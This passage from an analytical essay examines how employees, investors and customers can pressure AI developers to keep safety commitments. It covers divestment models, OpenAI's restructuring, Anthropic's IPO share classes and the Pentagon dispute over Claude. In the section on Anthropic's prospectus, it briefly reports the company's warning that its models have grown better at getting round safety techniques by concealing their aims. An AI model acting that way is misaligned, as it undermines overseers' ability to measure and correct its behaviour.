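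A right to delay the change would suit the objectors better. If any 200 employees could hold it up for 60 days and make the company publish their reasons, the 250 could do so without winning a majority. And if staff could delay or block only changes that weaken a commitment, the shareholders among them could not use the power to demand a faster release. At worst, staff would not use it and the board would do what it had planned.

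Delay has drawbacks, however, because a weaker promise is sometimes more honest. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic's old rules put pressure on people to find that models were safe. If 200 employees could permanently block a correction to such rules, the company would have to keep a bad rule, but a 60-day delay would still let it make the change.

Critics can also object that staff represent only themselves, while a catastrophe would also harm people outside the company, who did not elect them. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff helped force out directors whose duty was to put safety first. This objection is a good reason not to let staff make the final decision, but it matters less if they can only delay a change and explain why they object. During the 60 days, legislators and regulators, who answer to the public, could read the objections and decide whether to act.

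## Investors: selling shares, withholding money and voting

Shareholders usually have votes, though mostly on who sits on the board, whereas employees would need a new charter, contract or law before they could vote on a safety commitment. Shareholders can also leave more easily than anyone else, because selling shares in a listed company takes seconds and costs almost nothing. Investors who have not yet paid for their shares can withhold their money.

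### How selling is meant to discipline managers

When many shareholders want to sell, the price falls until others will buy. The company loses no cash, because the money passes between investors, but a lower price can still hurt its managers. When the company next issues shares, it must give up a larger part of itself to raise the same sum. That makes capital more expensive, so some projects are no longer worthwhile. Executives paid in shares also become poorer immediately.

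Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion. Its managers drop a safeguard that costs $1 billion, and shareholders with $10 billion of stock sell in protest. Other investors still think the company is sound, so they buy once the price has fallen by 0.4 per cent. The protest has cut the company's value by $0.4 billion, but dropping the safeguard has added $1 billion. A chief executive with 0.5 per cent of the shares has lost $2 million from the protest and gained $5 million from dropping the safeguard. The sellers would have had to push the value down by more than $1 billion to change the managers' minds, and they couldn't because other investors bought the shares.

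One large shareholder may be a better check on managers than many small ones if she knows something that other investors don't. Admati and Pfleiderer (2009) modelled this case in *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism*. For example, a fund that owns 5 per cent of a company might learn privately that the managers are wasting money. The fund would gain by selling before the news got out, so its threat to sell is credible. Other investors would guess why it was selling and pay less for the shares, which would reduce the managers' pay. Managers who foresee this may decide not to waste the money.

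Admati and Pfleiderer found that a large shareholder's threat to sell often reduces conflict between managers and shareholders, but that giving the large shareholder more private information doesn't always make the threat more effective. The threat's effect also depends on whether managers are tempted to do something shareholders dislike or to avoid something shareholders want.

The fund in this model cares only about the value of its shares. After learning that a developer had secretly cut its safety tests, the fund would sell if it expected an accident or a lawsuit to cost more than the company had saved. If it expected the saving to be larger, it would keep its shares or buy more. The threat to sell therefore protects a safety commitment only when breaking it is bad for business.

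### What divestment does to the cost of capital

Two finance professors have estimated how much more a company pays for capital when ethical investors sell its shares. Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, found that the effect depends on three quantities:

- the share of all capital that belongs to socially conscious investors;
- the share of the economy that they refuse to own;
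- how closely the returns of the shunned companies follow those of the rest of the market.

The last of these matters because other investors have to buy the unwanted shares. If those shares rise and fall with the rest of these investors' holdings, owning more of them adds little risk, so a small discount is enough to persuade them to buy.

When investors refuse to own a company's shares, its cost of capital usually rises only slightly, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose investors demand an extra 0.1 percentage points of return a year for the part of the company's risk that they can't offset with other holdings. If a tenth of investors refuse to own the shares, the rest must each hold about 11 per cent more of them, and the extra return they demand also rises by about 11 per cent. This adds 0.011 points to the company's cost of capital, or $1.1 million a year on $10 billion.

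In Stanford GSB's *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, Berk gave two estimates of how much divestment raises a company's cost of capital. He and van Binsbergen put the increase at less than 0.01 percentage points, based on the money that ethical funds could be seen to manage. Using a trade group's much higher figure for ethical investment, which Berk thought almost certainly too high, raised the estimate to 0.08 points. Even then, $100 billion of capital would cost only $80 million more a year.

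These figures are for companies that ethical funds have avoided in the past. A boycott of AI shares might have a larger effect, because AI companies make up a large part of the stock market. If many investors shunned all of them, the remaining investors would have to hold a lot of similar risk. Shunning a single developer would have much less effect.

Selling also changes who votes. Berk and van Binsbergen point out that when a socially conscious investor sells, the buyer is unlikely to press for the same changes. This selective departure can happen within a day among shareholders, whereas a company that loses the researchers most critical of it needs months to replace them. Berk and van Binsbergen therefore advise investors to buy shares in companies they object to and press the managers to change, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

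### Why a vote can work when selling fails

*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares the two methods in a single model. Each company can be dirty or clean. A dirty company does harm h to people around the world, which it can avoid by paying a cost d to become clean. Society gains from the change if h is greater than d. The harm to any one person is so small that nobody would act out of self-interest.

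Some investors, however, put a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on the welfare of everyone else their decisions affect. The model also assumes that everybody knows the size of h and that the company must obey a shareholder vote.

In the example above, d is the $1 billion that the safeguard costs. If dropping it would do $5 billion of expected harm to other people, keeping it benefits society by a net $4 billion and costs each of the million shareholders $1,000. A shareholder votes to keep it if λ times $4 billion is more than $1,000. If her λ is 0.01, she counts the benefit as $40 million, which is far more than the $1,000 she loses.

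Selling requires a far larger sacrifice from an investor, because she has to give up shares that have become cheap. Less scrupulous investors then buy them, which undoes much of the effect. Broccardo and colleagues show that nobody sells unless the most responsible investors would pay most of d, the cost of the safeguard, alone. An investor with a λ of 0.01 would pay $50 million to prevent $5 billion of harm, but the safeguard costs $1 billion.

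| Weight on others (λ) | Value she puts on keeping the safeguard | Her vote | What she would pay to prevent the harm | Would she sell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drop it | Nothing | No |
| 0.01 | $40 million | Keep it | $50 million | No |
| 0.25 | $1 billion | Keep it | $1.25 billion | Possibly |

If 45 per cent of shareholders are like the investor in the top row, 50 per cent like the one in the middle and 5 per cent like the one at the bottom, the safeguard passes with 55 per cent of the vote. Without a vote, at most 5 per cent would sell.

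Voting produces the best result for society if most investors care even slightly about others, while selling does so only if everyone cares a great deal. When most investors are completely selfish, voting changes nothing and selling works better, though it usually achieves too little. Selling can also do harm, because a few very committed investors may force a company to spend more on preventing damage than the damage would have cost. The model behind these results assumes that investors can see who has sold and can promise not to buy back. If they can't, selling achieves even less.

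### Objections to the case for voting

A weight of 0.01 is larger than it sounds. An investor who applied it consistently would give up almost $40 million of her own money to make the rest of the world $4 billion better off, and very few people give to charity on that scale. If her weight were one in a million, she would count the benefit of the safeguard as $4,000, which is still more than the $1,000 she would lose, so she would vote to keep it. But an employee with the same weight and $44 million of the company's shares would lose $440,000, so he would vote to drop it.

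The argument for voting is convincing for people who save through a pension fund and own small stakes in many companies. It is weaker for founders, staff and venture capital firms, whose wealth is concentrated in one or a few companies. They hold a large part of the stock of AI developers.

Investors in AI also don't know h. If a shareholder believes the safeguard prevents only $0.5 billion of harm, she votes to drop it however much she cares about other people. She has to rely partly on what managers tell her, and they may argue, as Anthropic did in February 2026, that a careful company makes the world less safe by falling behind.

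Real votes are also weaker than those in the model. American shareholders' proposals on social questions usually only advise the board, and a small investor has little reason to pay for a campaign. Broccardo and colleagues expect some mutual funds to pay for campaigns instead, since a reputation for pressing companies on the environment attracts savers. They report that the share of environmental and social proposals winning a majority rose from 3 per cent in 2016 to 20 per cent in 2021. Support has fallen a good deal since.

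Selfish investors might still vote for safety if they own enough of the economy. If one developer's model caused a catastrophe, a fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money on many of them, not only on the developer. Broccardo and colleagues leave this argument out of their model, but it is probably the best reason to expect large pension and index funds to defend a safety commitment. A fund that owns shares in several AI developers also gains little when one overtakes another, so it should object less than the founders would to a slowdown that all the developers join.

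### The conditions on OpenAI's money

A review cited by Broccardo and colleagues found that divestment has little lasting effect on the price of listed shares, but can have more effect on other kinds of investment. Few investors can supply a private company with billions of dollars, so if one refuses, the company may not find a replacement. OpenAI's investors used this power against a safeguard the company's founders had created.

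OpenAI used to limit how much its investors could make, so that the pursuit of profit would not override its mission. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In November 2023, the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman, which showed investors that this control could hurt their interests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls the huge pressure investors put on the board before Altman returned.

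In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, they could ask for their money back if the company had not restructured as a for-profit business within two years. In March 2025 OpenAI announced another round of up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. The first $10 billion was due in April and the other $30 billion at the end of the year. SoftBank said that the second payment would shrink to $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025, which would have halved the round to $20 billion.

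In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profit. The nonprofit that controlled the business would have received shares but lost control. Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had the legal power to challenge the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

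The company completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. The restructuring removed the limits on investors' profits and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and dismiss the directors. The attorneys general also obtained safety conditions, including a power for the Foundation's safety committee to halt a model's release. SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December.

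In terms of the formal game, OpenAI gave way because it depended heavily on its investors and they could credibly withhold their money, which is a form of exit. The investors got the profit limits removed but accepted a structure that left the nonprofit in charge. That part of the safeguard survived largely because the attorneys general had constitutional voice and could have gone to court to defend it.

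An investor could use the same kind of condition to defend a safety commitment. For example, it might agree to pay a developer $10 billion in two equal instalments and cancel the second if the board dropped a promise to test every model before release. Dropping the promise would then cost the developer $5 billion, far more than a protest by small shareholders normally would. But the investor would have to want the promise kept, and SoftBank and the others had asked for something quite different.

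### What Anthropic's shareholders can vote on

Anthropic was in a stronger position when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and financial investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total |
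| F | A company owned by seven founders | No | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Anthropic's public shareholders have Class A votes on any matter put to shareholders generally, including the election of three of the seven directors, but the founders can outvote all of them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that a majority of the founders decides how to cast their special share, so any four of the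 seven founders can control its vote.

Public shareholders' votes can matter if the founders are deadlocked, because the special share is then voted the same way as Class A holders have voted. They would also matter more if the special share lapsed, which happens once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Neither a deadlock nor a lapse seems likely soon.

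Anthropic's shareholders don't vote on revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board approves. Anthropic, like OpenAI's restructured business, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people the company affects as well as those of shareholders. Delaware law lets anyone who holds at least $2 million of such a company's listed stock sue to enforce that duty. But the law requires only that directors make an informed and reasonable decision without a conflict of interest, so a suit to restore the promise to pause would probably fail.

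### What the Trust controls

If all four directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust opposed weakening a safety commitment, the board could not approve the change. The trustees are also supposed to have no financial stake in the company, so the Trust is the most promising defender of a commitment.

The Trust's power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They have to choose directors who will resist, replace those who don't, and keep the seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant in early October. The Trust's directors were therefore only three of six, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

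The existing trustees appoint new members for renewable one-year terms, so nobody outside the company chooses them. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public. In late October it had four members: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its members may be independent enough to resist commercial pressure, but they would need advice from people who understand the models to know when to do so.

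### What Anthropic told investors about safety

The prospectus contains much more about danger than about promises. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks to the business in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their aims, so it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.

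These warnings tell investors what could go wrong without obliging Anthropic to prevent it. They also protect the company, because a shareholder who loses money after an accident will find it hard to argue that she wasn't warned. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public, although securities law requires only the one for investors.

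Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as promising very little about slowing down. Apart from giving outside evaluators access, the company wants any measures to pace development to apply to the whole industry. He also thinks it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors who bought the shares could therefore not complain later that they had expected Anthropic to pause alone.

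### The "not a safe AI company" statement and demand for the shares

On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, as well as some people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

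Investors wanted more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell. On 17 November it was offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $61 billion at the midpoint. A day later it sold 980 million at $83, for about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The banks then used their full option to buy another 147 million shares, bringing the public sale to $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

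Investors may not have read the statement before ordering shares, because it came out on the day Anthropic set the price, when most large buyers had probably placed their orders. But the February revision had been public for nine months and the first version of the prospectus for three weeks, and neither visibly reduced demand. Investors who objected strongly to the company's conduct could have bought nothing, leaving the shares to people who minded less.

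The later share price is slight evidence of how investors regard restraint. The shares fell below $83 within a week of the sale, but by 4 December they stood about 45 per cent above that price, Fortune reported. Four days earlier, Amodei had announced the six-week delay in releasing new models. Other news may have lifted the price, and six weeks is a short time, but the delay evidently did not drive shareholders away.

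### Which investors could defend a commitment

Public shareholders have little power over Anthropic because it no longer needs much from them. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company kept about $117 billion from the two sales after costs. It already had $131 billion in hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from 30 September. Investors could have put far more pressure on Anthropic before 18 November, by refusing to buy unless it restored a promise, than they can now by selling.

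A falling share price would still hurt the people in charge of Anthropic. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price, so a fall of 10 per cent would cost each about $2 billion. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stock, which should weaken the effect on them, but a fall would also affect their staff. But to use this pressure, shareholders would have to sell when Anthropic weakened a safety commitment and hold when it kept one. Most investors have more reason to do the opposite if they expect the commitment to reduce profits.

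Amazon owns about 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google about 13.4 per cent, but their shares carry no votes on general matters. Suppliers have power through their contracts, which govern when Anthropic can draw further financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Google still has $10 billion of conditional financing to provide, and the chip maker AMD up to $2.5 billion. Zinner notes that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic. A supplier that did would probably not demand a pause, because companies that sell chips and computing capacity gain when their customer trains larger models, and Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

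Large pension and index funds have better reasons to defend a safety commitment, since a catastrophe would damage their other investments. They could ask the Trust to appoint directors who would resist weaker rules, or sue if the board ignored its public purpose. But they cannot outvote the founders, and index funds cannot easily sell their shares. Their best opportunity may come when Anthropic next needs outside money to pay for its $900 billion of commitments. They could then lend or invest on the condition that it keeps a particular promise. SoftBank attached a condition to its funding of OpenAI, though for a different purpose.

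## Customers: switching, boycotts and government contracts

A subscriber who objects to a developer's conduct can cancel and join a rival the same day. The developer then loses her money unless it finds a new customer, whereas an investor who objects has to sell her shares to someone else. Customers might therefore seem well placed to punish a developer that weakens its safety commitments.

### How long subscribers stay

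The best evidence on how readily customers leave comes from bank card records. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, searched anonymised records from the payments company Fiserv for payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the developer of Grok. The records covered 174 million American consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. Because someone who mostly pays with another card may look like a non-customer, the main analysis counted people only in months when they made at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million consumers (Nordqvist 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*).

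In April 2026, 2.9 per cent of these consumers paid for at least one of the four companies' services. 2.4 per cent paid for OpenAI's and 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's. Nearly all were on plans that cost $30 a month or less.

After a year, the four AI companies had kept between 20 and 45 per cent of their subscribers. OpenAI kept about 45 per cent and Anthropic about 30, according to Faisal's *Harvard Study* (2026), a news report on the research. Netflix and Spotify kept roughly 70 per cent in the same data.

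High subscriber turnover makes cancellations in protest hard to detect. By Faisal's figures, of 1,000 people who subscribe to an OpenAI service for the first time, about 230 have stopped paying after one month, 350 after three months and 550 after a year. If 20 of the 1,000 cancelled because OpenAI had weakened a safety commitment, its managers would have to distinguish them from 530 others who left because of the price, a better rival or lack of use.

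Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major model releases. They also built a statistical model of customer preferences and concluded that people care much more about having some AI service than about which company provides it. Faisal reports an estimate that a 10 per cent price rise would cut demand by 46 per cent.

The card records leave out a great deal:

- people who use only the free versions;
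- business accounts;
- customers outside the United States;
- possibly, subscriptions that people buy through Apple's or Google's app store.

They also show only that a customer paid, not why she chose one company or left another. Two of the four researchers advise Fiserv, one of them for pay. The paid adviser states that the company did not direct the work.

This shows that customers switch readily, but not that they do so for safety reasons. The pattern around new releases suggests that many leave for a better model. If so, the freedom to switch may discourage developers from taking safety measures. A developer that delays a model for more safety tests gives its rivals time to attract its subscribers, and one that raises its price to pay for safeguards could lose many of them. Anthropic's six-week delay in releasing new models, announced on 30 November, would be a good test of this, but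 the card data stop seven months earlier.

### Business customers

Individual subscribers matter much more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which depends mostly on businesses. Subscribers provided about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, according to Egan and colleagues, but only about 20 per cent of Anthropic's. If 5 per cent of each company's subscribers left, OpenAI would lose about 3 per cent of its revenue and Anthropic about 1 per cent.

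Businesses seem to try several models and then settle on one. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied how firms used models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers. The share of firms using more than one model had grown, but most firms still did the bulk of their work with a single model. The leading models and developers changed often.

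Individuals seem to spread their use more widely. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey, found that 82 per cent of 170 active users had used at least two assistants. People who already know a second assistant can drop the first more easily. Paying for several was also common in the card data, but it became less common as the models grew more capable.

Switching usually takes more work for a business than for a subscriber, because the business may need to check a new supplier's security, adapt its software and retrain its staff. But a business also has a contract large enough to negotiate over. A bank that spent $50 million a year on Claude could ask for a particular safety commitment as a condition of renewal. None of these studies shows businesses doing this, and the customer that tried to bargain over a developer's limits in the winter of 2025–26 wanted them removed.

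### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave military users looser terms than its ordinary ones. These allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The limits were only written terms, because Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor block prohibited uses.

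In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the lawsuit that followed, describes the negotiations. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also worried that surveillance with AI might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

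On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

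Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because a customer who can easily replace a supplier does not need to compel it to keep supplying. In terms of the formal game, he claimed to have a credible exit, but his second threat suggested that the Pentagon depended on Claude more than he admitted.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave agencies that needed time to replace them, such as the Pentagon, up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred companies that do business with the military from dealing commercially with Anthropic in any way. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Anthropic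 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

An ordinary customer who leaves withdraws only her own business, but the government also tried to make other customers leave, which the court called a "secondary boycott". More than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic about the ban, many of them afraid of the consequences of dealing with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon agreement had been worth at most $100 million a year on average, but Anthropic estimated that the full ban could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

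### OpenAI's deal and the rush to Claude

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Many people saw the deal as a betrayal because Altman had promised his staff that day to keep the same limits as Anthropic.

Consumers reacted to the deal at once. On 28 February uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent in a day, and Claude climbed to first place in Apple's App Store. The QuitGPT campaign, which had begun earlier over other complaints about OpenAI, urged people to cancel their subscriptions.

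In early March OpenAI amended the deal to rule out intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. This was a real concession by the Pentagon, which had just punished a company for insisting on a similar limit. But the ban was narrower than Amodei had wanted. He had worried that surveillance could sweep up more than its users intended, and a ban on intentional surveillance might not prevent that. OpenAI remained a military supplier, and the Pentagon had the replacement for Claude that it needed.

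### The dispute in court

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The federal court in California suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it.

The District Court doubted that anyone in the government feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". By April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose any supplier. In Hirschman's terms, the government was entitled to exit, but not to use state power against a supplier for speaking up.

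Anthropic did worse in Washington, where it challenged the Pentagon's use of a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. On 8 April a panel of the federal appeals court there refused to suspend the designation. The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding that Hegseth had acted within his authority.

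On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

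For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain. The California ruling rejected the much wider attempt to cut Anthropic off from the rest of the government and from contractors' unrelated business. A developer that refuses a government's terms may therefore lose that customer and need months in court to keep the others.

### How many people left ChatGPT

The most widely quoted figures from that weekend are a poor measure of how many customers OpenAI lost. A 295 per cent rise in removals means that almost four times as many people removed the app as on the day before, but the size of the loss depends on how many people normally remove it. If an app has 100 million users and 50,000 remove it on a normal day, a 295 per cent rise brings removals to 197,500. The extra 147,500 are about 0.15 per cent of all users. If the normal number is 5,000, the same rise means an extra loss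 of only about 0.015 per cent.

People can also remove an app without leaving the service. Someone who deletes ChatGPT from her phone can still use it in a web browser, and if she has a subscription, she keeps paying until she cancels it. She may reinstall the app a week later. The figure for removals leaves out anyone who cancels her subscription but keeps the app.

QuitGPT's own counts ran from 700,000 to 2.5 million, but they come from different dates and cover different kinds of action, so they don't show that the boycott more than tripled in size. Cancelling a $20-a-month subscription costs OpenAI $240 a year, but people who sign a pledge or share a post may never have paid for one.

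Faisal estimates that the 2.9 per cent of American consumers who paid for AI in April amount to about 6 million people, of whom about 5 million would be OpenAI subscribers. If the campaign's 2.5 million had all been paying Americans who cancelled, OpenAI would have lost about a third of its American subscribers in a few weeks. It is far more likely that most of the 2.5 million used the free version, lived in other countries or supported the campaign without cancelling anything.

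| Figure | What it measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 295 per cent rise in uninstalls | Removals of the ChatGPT app in one day, compared with the day before | How many users OpenAI lost, or for how long |
| Claude first in the App Store | How its recent downloads compared with other apps' | How many people kept using it or paid |
| 700,000 to 2.5 million QuitGPT supporters | Actions the campaign counted at different times | How many subscriptions people cancelled |
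| 0.5 per cent of American consumers paying Anthropic in April | Card payments | Why they paid, and probably some app-store purchases |

Only the last figure concerns money that a developer received. Anthropic's share of paying consumers tripled from a small base between January and April 2026, according to Faisal. Even then, almost five times as many people were paying OpenAI.

Nobody has published comparable figures for the months since April, so it is unclear whether Claude's new subscribers stayed. Anthropic normally keeps about half of its new subscribers for three months and 40 per cent for six. If those who joined in March behaved like earlier customers, most had left by September. They may have been more loyal, because a rival's next model would not remove their reason for joining.

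### What the boycott can take credit for

Several overlapping causes may explain Anthropic's growth in early 2026. Faisal links the tripling to the release of Claude 4.6, a better model, which fits the general pattern of switching. Publicity probably helped too. When the president attacks a company by name, people who have never heard of its product may download it out of curiosity, whatever they think about autonomous weapons.

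OpenAI had also begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, which could have driven away subscribers and free users who didn't care about the Pentagon. It introduced a cheaper subscription too, which may have kept some users who would otherwise have left, as the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026) noted in April. Anthropic was tightening Claude's usage limits because it could not keep up with demand, so some people who wanted to switch may have found that Claude couldn't do enough work for them.

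It is even harder to tell what persuaded OpenAI to amend its agreement. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees were signing "We Will Not Be Divided" in the same days, and OpenAI's staff could point to what Altman had told them on 27 February. Staff and customers wanted much the same thing, so one cannot tell from the concession which group won it. The bad press may also have embarrassed Altman, or he may have come to think the original wording was careless.

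The boycott probably contributed to OpenAI's decision to amend the deal, because OpenAI got most of its revenue from consumers and could not know in the first week how long they would keep leaving. But OpenAI may have paid more attention to its staff, who are much harder to replace than subscribers. OpenAI could clarify the boycott's role by publishing daily cancellations from February to April, with the reasons people gave. If cancellations had already returned to normal when it made the decision, there would be less reason to think the boycott influenced it.

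### One large customer and many small ones

The Pentagon and the boycotters used exit for opposite purposes. The Pentagon, which had a $200 million agreement, pressed for weaker limits. Many boycotters, most of whom paid $20 a month or nothing, left the company that seemed to have given up its limits and rewarded the one that had kept them.

Small customers may have made up for the lost Pentagon contract. By Faisal's conversion, Anthropic had about 1 million paying American customers in April, some 670,000 more than in January. If each of the added customers paid $20 a month for a year, they would bring in about $160 million, while the contract could have been worth $100 million a year. Many of them would have come for the new model anyway, and if past patterns hold, most will leave within a year. Still, the rough size of these sums suggests that a developer can afford to refuse a single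 large customer if the public approves.

Small customers could not have made up for the revenue at risk from the wider ban. Replacing even $2 billion a year would take more than 8 million subscribers at that price, about eight times as many as Anthropic had in the United States. The courts have so far protected Anthropic from most of that loss.

The Pentagon was also in a better position to negotiate than the boycotters. It told Anthropic exactly what it wanted, in draft contract language, and set a deadline. Hegseth could decide alone to leave, whereas the boycotters needed thousands of strangers to act with them. Leaving ChatGPT was easy for each of them because Claude was a close substitute, so they did not need the strong concern for others that shareholders in Broccardo, Hart and Zingales's model must have before they sell. But most could say only that they disliked the deal, which left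 OpenAI to decide how small a change would satisfy them.

Neither side fully got its way. Anthropic kept its two limits and OpenAI tightened its terms, but the Pentagon obtained AI from other companies, including Google, which agreed in April to allow any lawful use of its AI on classified networks. Each supplier that accepted such terms made it easier for the Pentagon to do without one that refused.

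The boycotters' choice of cause also shows which commitments customers are likely to defend. On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published the policy that dropped its promise to pause development. Four days later people were making Claude the most popular app in the App Store. They may not have known about the change, which drew much less attention than the quarrel with the president. Killer robots and mass surveillance are easy to understand, and OpenAI's deal gave people an obvious company to leave and another to join. A customer who objected to Anthropic dropping its promise had no such choice, because the developers of ChatGPT and Gemini had no such promise either.

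## Harms that leaving does not escape

Customers who cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon could still be affected by any surveillance the deal made possible. Hirschman called such a harm a public evil, because it affects people whether or not they belong to the organisation that causes it. One of his examples was a family that moves its children from a failing public school to a private one. The children get better lessons, but they still grow up among neighbours and voters whom the public school has taught badly.

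Hirschman pointed out that members of an organisation can both produce a harm and suffer from it. If they leave, they stop producing the harm but still suffer from it. So before resigning, a researcher who fears a catastrophe has to ask how the developer will behave without her.

### How a public evil lowers the value of leaving

In the formal game between a developer and a researcher, E was the value to her of leaving rather than staying on the new terms. Suppose she thinks the chance of a catastrophe is p if she stays and q if she leaves, and let H be the harm it would do her, in units where the restored commitment is worth 1. Leaving is then worth E − (q − p)H. The danger she faces either way cancels out, so only the danger added by her absence makes leaving less attractive.

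In the earlier example, the researcher got her commitment back, with E at 0.3 and the developer's dependence on her at 1.5. If H is 1,000, p is 2 per cent and q is 2.04 per cent, her absence adds 0.0004 × 1,000, or 0.4, to the harm she expects, so leaving is worth 0.3 − 0.4, or −0.1. The developer knows she will stay and would ignore a complaint, so she says nothing, and the developer ends up with 2.5 instead of 1.5.

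If the developer becomes more reckless, she may think that her absence would add 0.08 percentage points to the risk. Leaving is then worth −0.5, so she is even less likely to go. A baker's customers eventually leave if the bread gets bad enough, but Hirschman thought that people who help to produce a public evil may become more convinced that they must stay as it gets worse.

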